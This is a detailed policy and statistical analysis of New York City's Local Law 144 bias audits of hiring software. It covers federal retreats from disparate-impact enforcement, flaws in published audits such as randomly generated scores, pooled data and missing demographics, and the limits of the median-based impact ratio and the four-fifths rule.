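- The plaintiff must prove that the specific hiring practice caused the disparity.
- The employer need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.
- The plaintiff must then prove that another practice would serve the employer equally well, including on cost, with less disparity.

On this reading, if a résumé screener advanced women at 0.6 times the rate of men, the employer could defend it by saying that the software screens for relevant experience. The plaintiff would then have to find an equally good screener with a smaller gap, probably without access to either product.

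Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Employers can still face disparate-impact liability under Title VII, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel also accepts that statistics can help to prove intentional discrimination, and it expressly does not address age discrimination. The exception for age matters little here because the city's audits do not measure age.

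New York's own rules on discriminatory impact also still apply. Mills reports that 14 state attorneys general jointly reaffirmed disparate-impact liability in September 2026, and that in June a federal judge let most claims proceed in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit by job applicants against a large vendor of hiring software. An employer with a low published ratio can therefore worry less about the EEOC, but private plaintiffs and state officials could still use the ratio against the employer.

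On its own, this should make employers slightly more willing to publish. But the opinion also makes it riskier to act on an audit. The office argues that even a race-neutral step counts as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter "racial balance". On that reasoning, an employer that published a ratio of 0.6 for Black applicants and then replaced the tool to raise it could face a federal claim from a rejected white applicant. Local Law 144 was supposed to encourage such replacements. A cautious lawyer might now advise a client not to calculate the ratio.

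The retreat might also disrupt the audits. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 21 July 2026 to propose ending the annual form on which larger employers report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers. Local Law 144 takes its audit categories from this federal reporting requirement. If the requirement ends, the city may have to write the categories into its own law. The EEOC also plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it has sent the proposal to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not change the city's calculations, but the 0.8 benchmark that readers use to interpret the results would lose its official federal source.

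All this has probably not changed most employers' decisions. Publishing a low ratio is less risky than it was in 2023, but it still has little benefit, and reweighting the criteria is still easier.

### Whether leaving the law's scope can be a good thing

Employers who avoid the law might still be doing what its supporters wanted. If a company stops using an algorithm in New York, or relies on it less, the algorithm has less opportunity to discriminate there. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry by making vendors' customers pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. They say there is some evidence of this from employers who claim to have stopped using the tools in the city.

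The evidence is thin, since their survey found only one such employer and Kumarasamy knew only of discussions. That employer kept its tools for jobs elsewhere, so applicants outside New York did not benefit. White's clients, who shelved their audits because they already had enough human involvement, showed no sign of having changed how they hired.

The benefit also depends on which route the employer takes. Switching a tool off removes its influence. Shifting one percentage point of weight from the software to the interview has the same legal effect but leaves almost all of that influence in place, and an employer choosing purely on cost would do the latter.

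Even if an employer stops using the tool entirely, applicants benefit only if the human reviewers who replace it are fairer. Wright and colleagues concede that using hiring algorithms less would by definition reduce algorithmic bias, but they say it is hard to know whether overall discrimination would rise or fall. To find out, an employer would have to calculate the same ratios for its human reviewers, before and after the change, and Local Law 144 gives it no reason to.

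## Analysis of the published audits: what auditors measured and reported

The only public evidence of how these tools treat New York applicants is in the audits that employers and vendors chose to post. Gerchick and colleagues combined the 116 audits they found into one dataset, and about half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The ratios, whether low or high, are weak evidence about a particular employer, because many were calculated from other employers' records or from invented applicants, and most leave out people whose sex or race the employer did not know.

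### How the team read the reports

The reports covered tools from 22 vendors and came from 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20 percent of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16 percent.

The reports were PDFs, slide decks and web pages. The team extracted the tables with software, copied by hand what the software could not read, and checked every entry against the original. Each row of the dataset gives one group's result in one audit. All the audits concerned hiring, and none covered promotion alone.

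In some of the original audits' tables, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, as given in the same table. The team kept these figures as published because correcting them would have meant guessing which number was wrong. In 86 percent of audits, the team could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. In 62 percent, it could not tell which job the audit concerned, and in 3.4 percent it could not find the auditor's name.

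Later reports have similar problems. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers the Matching Model, a tool from the vendor Eightfold AI that scores how well a candidate fits a job. The summary lists a scoring rate of 0.599 for men and 0.624 for women, which makes the men's impact ratio 0.960, but its table lists 0.932. It also lists 60.3 million applications with unknown race but only 50.9 million with unknown race or unknown sex. The second number can't be smaller than the first, because it includes everyone in the first. Neither mistake moves a ratio across 0.8. Employers file nothing with the city, so no official routinely checks the arithmetic.

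### Records from other employers

Of the 44 reports, 33 (75 percent) used historical data and seven (16 percent) used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the other four (9 percent) used.

Historical data is usually the better kind, but it does not have to come from the employer that posts the audit. Auditors can pool records from several employers, so the team often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer. Employers also set different cut-offs for the same tool, so a pooled result may not reflect any single employer's actual hiring.

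The vendor Phenom (2024) posted one such audit, of a tool called Fit Score. The audit used data from multiple employers, covering jobs across the United States in several job families, and put all the scores on a common scale. Franklin Templeton's *AEDT Bias Audit*, on the investment company's careers site, describes an audit of Fit Score in almost the same words. A Franklin Templeton applicant who reads this page learns how the tool scored applicants to a group of employers, for jobs that may be very different from the one she wants.

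Galdon Clavell and González Sendino noticed that the population breakdowns in some published audits did not look like New York's. They recommend requiring data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. DCWP requires neither, and says only that an audit limited to a certain region or period should include the reason for the limit.

Employers can also change how a tool works. Eightfold's customers can adjust how the Matching Model reads a job's requirements, and BABL AI notes that its 2025 tests did not include such adjustments. An employer that has adjusted the model is using a version the audit did not examine, even if it posts the audit as its own. The trading firm Jump Trading hosts BABL AI's report on its website. The report covers about 75 million applications to Eightfold's customers and has no separate figures for Jump Trading.

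### Scores that no tool produced

The worst audits used test data. Landed (2024), a vendor whose system does not record applicants' sex or race, posted an audit by Conductor AI. The auditor invented 35,000 applicants, 5,000 for each of seven racial or ethnic groups, half of them men and half women. It then used a random-number function in Python to give each one a score between 0 and 100, without running any of them through Landed's tool.

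All the impact ratios fell between 0.95 and 1.00, as they were bound to. When 2,500 people receive random scores, the share above the median will nearly always be within two or three percentage points of 50 percent. A ratio below 0.8 would have required a group in which only about 41 percent scored above the median, which is nine standard errors below 50 percent. The result depended entirely on how many people the auditor invented. With 25 per combined group instead of 2,500, the random scores would almost certainly have produced several ratios below 0.8.

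This does not appear to satisfy even the city's loose requirements. DCWP allows test data when an employer lacks demographic records, but its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a scoring rate in terms of scores that an AEDT has calculated, and these scores came from Python's random-number function. The report at least describes its method in full, so anyone at the city who read its opening paragraph would have seen the problem.

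A year later, Landed (2025) posted a new audit that used the same method with another 35,000 invented applicants. The ratios again ranged from 0.95 to 1.00.

Gerchick and colleagues also found test data that produced identical selection rates for every group. Their example is BABL AI's 2024 audit of an image-analysis tool from HackerRank, a company that runs coding tests. Identical rates may mean that the tool handles every case correctly, or that the test data were too easy to reveal a difference between groups.

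BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) describes an audit with better test data. It covers Eightfold's AI Interviewer, which uses one large language model (LLM) to question candidates by voice and another to score the transcripts. For sex, the audit used real interviews with 1,250 men and 395 women. There was too little real data on race, so an LLM played the candidates in 1,666 synthetic interviews, 238 for each racial or ethnic group. In each interview, it adopted one of 12 personas, such as "competent", "anxious" or "evasive". The candidate's name was the only sign of race. The lowest impact ratio was 0.963 for race and 0.939 for race and sex combined.

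This test would show a gap if the scoring model marked people down for their names, but it can't show what happens when candidates differ in more than their names. For example, the AI Interviewer transcribes speech before scoring it, and the synthetic interviews would not reveal whether the transcription software made more errors with some accents. BABL AI warned prominently that real interviews might differ from the synthetic ones, but did not change its favourable opinion.

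### The same results under several names

Gerchick and colleagues found that some audits contained the same numbers as others. They call results "silent duplicates" if the tool, group and number of applications match, as well as the impact ratio and data dates where those are reported. The reports do not mention the repetition.

Some of the repetition was within one report, where an auditor tried two cut-offs for the same tool. In one audit for the retailer Burlington, the auditor compared the top two tiers of scores with the bottom tier, and then the top tier with the bottom two. Both comparisons gave the same result for women of two or more races.

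The other duplicates appeared in different companies' reports. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the video-interview company HireVue, seem to include results from the same analyses. All the duplicates were in audits by DCI Consulting Group, and all but one described HireVue tools. The law allows pooling, so this is lawful and the auditor has not necessarily done anything wrong. But an applicant who compares JetBlue's audit with Pfizer's may think the results describe two separate employers when they come from the same calculation.

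The duplicates also weaken the dataset because the 116 audits represent fewer than 116 independent tests, and a single HireVue analysis may count several times in the percentages.

Audits are also hard to compare across years. Thirteen of the 2023 reports had a 2024 successor, and nearly all the successors used the same auditor and the same type of data. The second audit of HackerRank's plagiarism detector appears to have used data from the same period as the first, so an employer can apparently meet the yearly requirement by having the previous year's calculation repeated. The recruiting company RippleMatch used newer data, and Paradox, another vendor, mixed new data with old.

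Even where the data is new, a change in the ratios is hard to interpret. Reports seldom give a version number, so if a ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.85, readers often can't tell whether the vendor improved the tool or different people applied. If the employer overwrote the old report, there may be nothing to compare the new one with.

### How often ratios fell below 0.8

In the ACLU-led dataset, 53 percent of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The student search's results seem very different. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in 13 reports, and only nine were below 0.8.

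Most of the contrast comes from what each team counted.

| What was counted | Share below 0.8 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Single impact ratios | 2.3% (9 of 386) | *Null Compliance* |
| Sets of results for one tool by sex, by race, or by both combined, with at least one low ratio | 23% | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Whole audits with at least one low ratio | 53% | Gerchick and colleagues |

A complete audit has 23 impact ratios. If each had a 2.3 percent chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42 percent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A low rate per ratio is therefore compatible with a high rate per audit. Real ratios are not independent, and low ones probably cluster in the same audits, which would lower the 42 percent. Gerchick and colleagues also had more reports, including a second year's, so the two samples may also differ.

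The nine low ratios could also have come from anywhere between one and nine of the 13 reports, so the share of reports with low ratios in the student search could be anywhere from 8 to 69 percent.

*Null Compliance* states that 96 percent of published audit reports had ratios above 0.8, and Gerchick and colleagues repeat the figure as a share of impact ratios. Neither version fits the counts. With 13 reports, the closest possible shares are 92 percent (12 reports) and 100 percent (all 13). Nine of the 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, which leaves 97.7 percent above it. The count of nine is therefore the figure to use.

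Both ways of counting are valid. The count per ratio makes the tools look good partly because every complete audit has at least three ratios that are 1.00 by definition, one for the top group in each breakdown. In the count per audit, one small group with a low rate is enough to make a tool look bad, and a small group can easily have a low rate by chance. Neither percentage shows how an applicant's own group fared, which is what she would mostly want to know.

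All of the low ratios appeared in the breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, none in the results by sex alone. In 41 percent of the sets with a low ratio, the tool advanced or highly scored a non-white group at less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. In the other 59 percent, the disadvantaged group and the comparison group both varied, with no clear pattern. This is weak evidence of a consistent racial bias across tools, though individual tools may still be racially biased.

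Men and women can also have similar results overall but larger gaps when sex and race are considered together. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) gives men a ratio of 0.962. Among white candidates, however, 67.8 percent of women reached the median score, compared with 62.2 percent of men, while among Asian candidates men did slightly better. The lowest ratio in the combined results is 0.880, for Asian women.

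All these figures describe published audits only, and the withheld ones could well look worse.

### Ratios that do not follow the definition

By definition an impact ratio cannot exceed 1.00, yet 54 percent of the audits had at least one that did.

Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools. DCI described aggregating the data in a way that sometimes meant the comparison group was not the one with the highest rate. The only other audit with this problem, posted by the data company ZoomInfo, seems to have compared every group with the one that had the highest rate among groups making up more than 2 percent of applicants. A smaller group with a higher rate then got a ratio above 1.

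Auditors have a sensible reason to avoid a tiny comparison group. If only three people from one group apply and the tool advances all three, every other group will look bad by comparison. But using a group with less than the top rate raises every ratio. Suppose a tool advances 60 percent of a small group, 50 percent of a large one and 42 percent of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.84 when compared with the large group, but 0.70 when compared with the small one, as the city's definition requires. If all auditors had followed that definition, probably more than 53 percent of audits would have had a ratio below 0.8.

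Eightfold departs from the rule in a different way. Its 2026 results count people who score at or above the median, while the rule counts only those who score above it. This would hardly matter with a continuous score, but the Matching Model gives zero to five stars in half-star steps, so many candidates probably score exactly at the median. For example, if 50 percent of women and 40 percent of men score above the median, and another 20 percent of each score exactly at it, the men's ratio under the rule is 0.80. Counting ties raises the rates to 70 and 60 percent and the ratio to 0.86. Eightfold's page does not give the number of ties, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratios under the rule.

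For a few tools, a higher ratio means a worse outcome for the group. HackerRank's plagiarism detector and image-analysis tool flag people for something undesirable. If the detector flags 10 percent of one group for cheating and 5 percent of another, the first group gets a ratio of 1.00 and the second gets 0.50, although the first is worse off. An applicant reading the audit report would have to notice this reversal without help. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of the ratios.

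### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

In 83 percent of the audits, data on some applicants' sex or race were missing. Applicants don't have to answer demographic questions, and the calculations leave out those who don't.

Some audits exclude a large majority of assessments because the candidate's sex or race is unknown. Eightfold's 2026 audit used 23.8 million assessments for its results by sex and excluded 75.0 million, or 76 percent of the total. For its results by race, it used 15.4 million and excluded 85.6 million, or 85 percent. The previous year's audit excluded 71 percent for sex and 79 percent for race.

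Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. For any group, they assumed that all the applicants of unknown sex or race might belong to it. At worst, the tool selected none of them, and at best it selected all of them. The group's true selection rate must then lie between two limits:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

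Here "selected" and "applicants" refer to the group's known members. Dividing both limits by the highest group's rate gives limits for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 90 of 200 women, the highest rate of any group is 50 percent, and 100 applicants did not state their sex. The women's rate is 45 percent and their reported ratio is 0.90. If all 100 were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 90 of 300 women, or 30 percent, and the ratio is 0.60. If all 100 were women whom it selected, the rate is 190 of 300, or 63.3 percent, and the figure is 1.27. (A figure above 1 means that women would have become the top group, and the men's ratio would have fallen instead.)

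This method gave a lower limit below 0.8 for 70 percent of the impact ratios in audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown.

The assumption is deliberately extreme and can't hold for every group at once, since the same 100 people can't all be women and all be men. The result therefore shows how little the published numbers rule out, not that 70 percent of the ratios are likely to be below 0.8. Where few people from a group apply, as with Native Hawaiians in many audits, a handful of applicants of unknown race could move the group's ratio to almost any value.

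The team also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. The share of ratios with a lower limit below 0.8 then fell to 28 percent. The literature the team reviewed suggested that this assumption was unlikely to hold. For example, people who expect discrimination may be more inclined to skip the question.

The 28 percent is not a best guess either, because the proportional assumption determines only which groups the missing people belong to and still allows for the tool having rejected all of them. A group's lowest possible ratio is then its reported ratio divided by one plus the number of unknown applicants per known applicant. If the example had 800 known applicants and 100 unknown, the women's lower limit would be 0.90 divided by 1.125, or 0.80. Even a reported ratio of 1.00 could fall below 0.8 if there were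 more than one unknown applicant for every four known ones.

The limits would be much narrower if auditors also published how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. The employer already has this information because the tool scored these applicants too. If the tool selected 45 of the 100 unknown applicants, the worst case for women is that all 55 rejected applicants were women and none of the 45 selected were.

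| What we assume about the 100 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All of them may be women, and the tool may have selected any number | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 25 are women, in line with the known applicants, and the tool may have selected any number of those | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Any number are women, but we know that the tool selected 45 of the 100 | 0.71 | 1.10 |

The third row requires one more published number but no assumption about who skips the question. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report results for applicants of unknown sex or race, which Local Law 144 does not require.

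For the Eightfold audit, the first method puts the men's ratio of 0.962 between about 0.15 and 1.50. The proportional assumption barely helps. The lower limit is still only 0.23, because there are more than three candidates of unknown sex for every one whose sex is known. The real ratio is very unlikely to be near either extreme. But even a sample of 23.8 million can mislead if the people who state their sex differ from the three-quarters who don't, and adding more candidates of the same kind wouldn't fix this.

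### Groups left out of the results

In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20 percent of impact ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups, by using the rule's exception for groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. Gerchick and colleagues also often found no ratios for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders or for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Holistic AI's audit for the property company Lendlease gave no impact ratios for any race or ethnicity, which went well beyond what the rule allows.

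Galdon Clavell and González Sendino use census data to show how many New Yorkers the exception could affect. American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 0.2 percent of the city's population, and Pacific Islanders about 0.04 percent. Men and women of two or more races each make up less than 2 percent. If a tool's applicants matched the city's population, an auditor could leave out two of the seven racial groups and six of the 14 groups that combine race and sex, or eight of the 23 ratios in all.

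They say that the law systematically excludes these communities and want the 2 percent exception removed. This slightly overstates the exclusion, since the exception is optional and covers only a group's ratio, not its underlying rate. DCWP added the exception after comments on the draft, and according to *Null Compliance* the concern was that tiny samples would distort the results. But it is a bad rule even for that purpose, because a percentage does not measure whether a sample is tiny. Eightfold's 2026 audit includes 46,422 Pacific Islanders, who are only 0.3 percent of the candidates of known race, so the auditor could have dropped their ratio despite having plenty of data, though it did not. In DCWP's own "culture fit" example, Pacific Islander men number four out of 168, or 2.4 percent, so the auditor must include their ratio. Three of the four scored above the median. If one of those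 three had not, the group's rate would have dropped from 75 to 50 percent.

A minimum number of people would work better than a minimum percentage. It would still leave out small groups in small audits, where pooling records from several employers may be the only way to gather enough people.

### What it means to pass

Local Law 144 has no pass mark, but some vendors and auditors have announced that tools passed. Gerchick and colleagues describe a dashboard that rated results for a tool from the vendor Beamery as green, yellow or red. Every result was green, and all were based on test data. Another vendor, Sense, wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not appear to report how many people were in each group or whether any applicants' demographics were missing.

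BABL AI gives each section of an audit a verdict, even when the audit lacks demographic data for most applicants. The team found no published BABL AI audit with a failing verdict. That may be partly because clients can decline to post bad results, but the criteria also make failure on disparate impact less likely than a reader would suppose. The criteria in both the 2025 and 2026 reports do not require an impact ratio above 0.8, but a company whose tool falls below 0.8 must offer a justification based on the possible causes. A tool that advanced women at half the rate of men could apparently pass if the company calculated the figure correctly, documented its method and explained the gap.

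BABL AI models its method on financial auditing, where the auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's statements are accurate and meet set criteria. Eightfold ran the bias tests for its audit itself, and BABL AI then inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed staff and observed some of the procedures. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who also sell audits, see this reliance on the audited company's data as a common weakness. They suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random sample of audited systems.

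An opinion of this kind can be useful to a professional reader, but a job applicant who sees "Disparate impact: PASS" will naturally take it to mean that the tool has no disparate impact. BABL AI states that it has not certified the model as free of bias. Eightfold's 2026 results page announces "We passed" at the top and repeats BABL AI's disclaimer near the bottom. Eightfold also claims on that page that women scored higher than men in every racial and ethnic group, but its own table shows that 62.1 percent of Asian women reached the median, compared with 64.1 percent of Asian men.

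Eightfold AI has a similar page for its AI Interviewer. *Responsible AI* (2026) says that the tool "passed all three audited sections" and that the company went beyond the law by also assessing age. The age assessment used inferred ages for 2,880 candidates, only 121 of whom were over 40. The law requires results for race, and these came entirely from interviews in which a language model played the candidate.

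## Mathematical analysis of the required metrics

Even with every applicant's sex and race on record, an auditor who followed DCWP's rule exactly could publish a ratio of 1.00 for a tool that leads an employer to interview three men for every woman. Some of the ratio's problems come from how the rule calculates it, and others come from what no ratio of this kind can measure.

### The median is rarely the real cut-off

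When a tool only scores people, the city's calculation compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 10 percent, made up of 150 men and 50 women, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. The required calculation does not show this gap because it counts everyone above the median equally, however high they scored.

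The scores don't need an odd shape for this to happen. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the men's average is just high enough to give women a ratio of 0.80 at the median. The ratio then gets worse as the employer becomes choosier:

| Whom the employer takes | Share of men | Share of women | Women's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% of all applicants | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.80 |
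| Top 10% | 12.4% | 7.6% | 0.61 |
| Top 1% | 1.36% | 0.64% | 0.47 |

*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) criticised the median before enforcement began. All four authors worked for Holistic AI, which sells audits under the law and so had a commercial interest in how the city defined them. But their argument is mathematical, and anyone can check it.

DCWP's first draft used a worse metric, which divided each group's mean score by the highest group's mean. Filippi and colleagues found that this ratio almost never fell below 0.8, even in clearly biased cases. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Two groups that average 40 and 50 points have a ratio of 0.80, but if the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio rises to 0.93 although nobody's rank has changed. The median metric avoids this problem because it depends only on rank.

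It still measures only one point in the distribution. In one of the team's synthetic examples, two groups both average 50, but the first has a standard deviation of 6 and the second 14. The mean and median ratios are both 1.00. A cut-off of 60 passes about 5 percent of the first group and 24 percent of the second, for a ratio of 0.20. A cut-off of 40 favours the first group instead, passing 95 percent of it and 76 percent of the second.

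The team then analysed the scores of 77,460 real candidates, whom a recruitment company had rated from 0 to 100 with ten machine-learning models. The company used a cut-off of 50. In four of 20 comparisons (ten models, each by sex and by ethnicity), the impact ratios calculated with the median and with the company's cut-off fell on opposite sides of 0.8, each time for one ethnic group.

| Model and group | Ratio of means | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off | Average ratio over all cut-offs | Share of cut-offs with a ratio of at least 0.8 |
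|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.50 |
| Model 3, two or more races | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.65 |
| Model 5, two or more races | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.66 |

Using the median hid a low ratio in models 1, 3 and 5 and falsely indicated one in model 2. The two ratios were nearly equal in model 1, so the median clearly hid a low ratio in only two of 20 comparisons. But this was an easy test because the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the team had expected the two ratios to agree. An employer that interviews the top 5 percent uses a cut-off much further from the median.

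The last two columns are the team's proposed alternatives, AucDI and PfDI. Let R(p) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects a proportion p of all applicants, and let π(p) be a weight for how likely that rejection rate is. Then:

AucDI = ∫₀¹ R(p) π(p) dp

PfDI = ∫₀¹ 1[R(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp

The term 1[…] equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 otherwise. AucDI is an average ratio, and PfDI is the chance that a randomly chosen cut-off gives a ratio of at least 0.8. Filippi and colleagues weighted all rejection rates equally and suggested 0.8 as a tentative threshold for both metrics.

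By that standard, AucDI also misses the clear cases in models 3 and 5, because good ratios at other cut-offs offset the bad one. PfDI catches both, but it also flags Asian candidates in model 2, whose ratio at the real cut-off was an acceptable 0.912. Neither is an obvious replacement for the median. The team itself says that auditors should calculate the ratio at the employer's cut-off when it is known. Gerchick and colleagues also want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores and to reflect how employers use those scores.

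New York's calculation can also mislead when scores have only a few levels. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had the language model GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often received at least a 4, though the sample was too small for precise estimates. The median rating was 4, so New York's calculation would count only the 5s. If the employer interviewed everyone with a 4 or better, its published ratios would show Black and Hispanic applicants ahead, even though white applicants were interviewed at a higher rate.

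Some employers have no cut-off. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) points out that an employer may interview people in rank order until it makes an offer. An employer may also choose a cut-off that men and women pass equally often, but then let a ranking that favours men influence later decisions. In both cases, auditors would have to publish ratios at several cut-offs, such as the top 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent.

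### Pooling can hide a disparity or invent one

DCWP lets auditors combine records from several employers, which can reverse the result. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 160 of 500 (32%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | 1.00 |

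Women advance at a lower rate than men at both employers, but at a much higher rate in the pooled data, where the men's impact ratio is 0.63. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most of the women applied to employer A, which advances most applicants, while most of the men applied to employer B, which doesn't.

Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose employer A advances 80 percent of both sexes and employer B advances 20 percent of both. If 400 men and 100 women apply to A, and 100 men and 400 women apply to B, the pooled rates are 68 percent for men and 32 percent for women. The women's ratio is 0.47, though neither employer treats them differently from men. The same can happen within one company if the auditor combines hard-to-get jobs with easy-to-get ones.

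An auditor can avoid the paradox by calculating each employer's ratio and then averaging the ratios, which gives the correct 0.75 in the table. But an average of 0.75 could also come from one employer at 1.00 and another at 0.50, so an applicant still needs the figure for the company she is applying to.

Parity also depends on who is in the data. Raghavan and Kim note that a model with equal selection rates in New York may have unequal ones in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later. A firm can therefore improve its results by choosing its data. For example, if it worries about its selection rate for one group, it can add well-qualified members of that group to the audit sample, which raises the measured rate without changing how the tool treats anyone.

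The random inspections that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose would make this harder. The regulator would run the system alongside its developers and auditors, check that the data matched real use, and test whether changing an applicant's group changed the result. A regulator could not easily replace these inspections with one standard dataset for every tool. As Raghavan and Kim explain, a tool that analyses video interviews needs videos, and one that scores questionnaires needs answers to its own questions.

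### The four-fifths rule ignores chance

Suppose a tool advances 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women. The women's ratio is 0.90, above 0.8. If the tool favoured neither sex, the typical chance gap between the two rates (the standard error) would be about 0.7 percentage points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 1.4 points. The actual gap of five points is about seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

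In small samples the rule errs in the other direction. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten. Both select 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, for a ratio of 0.67. If the smaller firm had selected one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would have been 0.67 for men instead.

| Men selected | Women selected | Women's ratio | Gap in standard errors | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
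|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.41 to 1.09 |
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.14 to 3.2 |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. Even the result for the firm with 200 applicants falls short of the two standard errors that statisticians usually require.

Chance alone often produces low ratios when groups are small. If a tool advances 20 percent of men and 20 percent of women in the long run, and 100 of each apply, the chance that one sex's ratio will be below 0.8 is roughly 40 percent. With 1,000 of each, it is about 1 percent. With seven racial groups of 100 people each, at least one low ratio is almost certain, because the rule compares every group with whichever one happened to have the highest rate.

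Replacing the ratio with a significance test would not solve the problem. With a million applicants in each group, a difference between selection rates of 50.0 and 49.8 percent is statistically significant, though the ratio is 0.996 and hardly anyone would call it discrimination. With ten applicants in each group, a test will miss even quite serious bias. Courts therefore look at both the size of a gap and its significance, according to Raghavan and Kim. Auditors could do the same by publishing a confidence interval beside each ratio.

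Someone must still decide what to presume when the data are inconclusive. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test and compares the test's starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, the firm that selected 30 men and 20 women passes, because its data do not rule out a true ratio of 1.00. The firm fails on the same data if the auditor instead presumes that the ratio is below 0.8 and requires the firm to disprove it. New York avoided this choice by setting no pass mark.

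The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. A less selective employer hires 90 percent and 73 percent, for a ratio of 0.81. With 1,000 applicants of each race, the gap is five hires at the first employer and 170 at the second, but only the first employer's ratio falls below four-fifths.

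### Why four-fifths is not the legal test

The four-fifths threshold does not determine whether an employer has broken discrimination law. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a "rule of thumb" for deciding which hiring practices to investigate. Under their guidelines, smaller gaps could still count as adverse impact if they were statistically and practically significant, and larger gaps might not if the samples were small.

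Courts have not treated the rule as decisive either. Raghavan and Kim cite the Supreme Court's remark in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that it had given courts no more than a rule of thumb. They also list *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) among the cases in which a ratio above 0.8 did not automatically clear the employer.

A marked disparity is also only the first step in proving discrimination, because the employer can still justify the practice. A tool with a ratio of 0.6 may be lawful if it predicts job performance well and no fairer method would serve the same purpose.

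Watkins and Chen (2024) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that computer scientists treated this one piece of the law as the whole. The mistake affects how companies build tools. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who test a model for group differences, remove the inputs that contribute to them, and rebuild it until it passes. This might make the model fairer, or it might only make it harder to sue over. A law that made 0.8 the pass mark would encourage the practice, so New York was probably right not to set one.

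The EEOC's regulatory agenda projected the final rescission of the federal guidelines for November 2026, according to National Law Review. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office had already removed its own references to them in July. Courts never relied on the four-fifths rule alone, so its loss would probably matter little in lawsuits.

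### What the ratio cannot measure

The largest omission is whether the tool picks good employees. Even random scores can produce excellent ratios, as they did in Landed's audits. A tool can also have good ratios while being accurate for one group and useless for another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each group would do the job well, and the tool advances 50 of each. The women's ratio is 1.00, even if 45 of the men it advances would do the job well and only 25 of the women would. In that case, a capable man has a 90 percent chance of advancing, while a capable woman has a 50 percent chance, the same as if the tool had picked women at random.

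Raghavan and Kim want audits conducted before a tool goes into use to report three further measures:

- Predictive validity is how accurately the tool predicts the outcome it is meant to predict, such as whether someone stays for two years.
- Differential validity is how much that accuracy varies between groups, as in the example above.
- Subgroup calibration is whether the same score means the same thing for everyone. If 80 percent of women who score 70 turn out to be good employees but only 65 percent of men who score 70 do, the tool underrates women.

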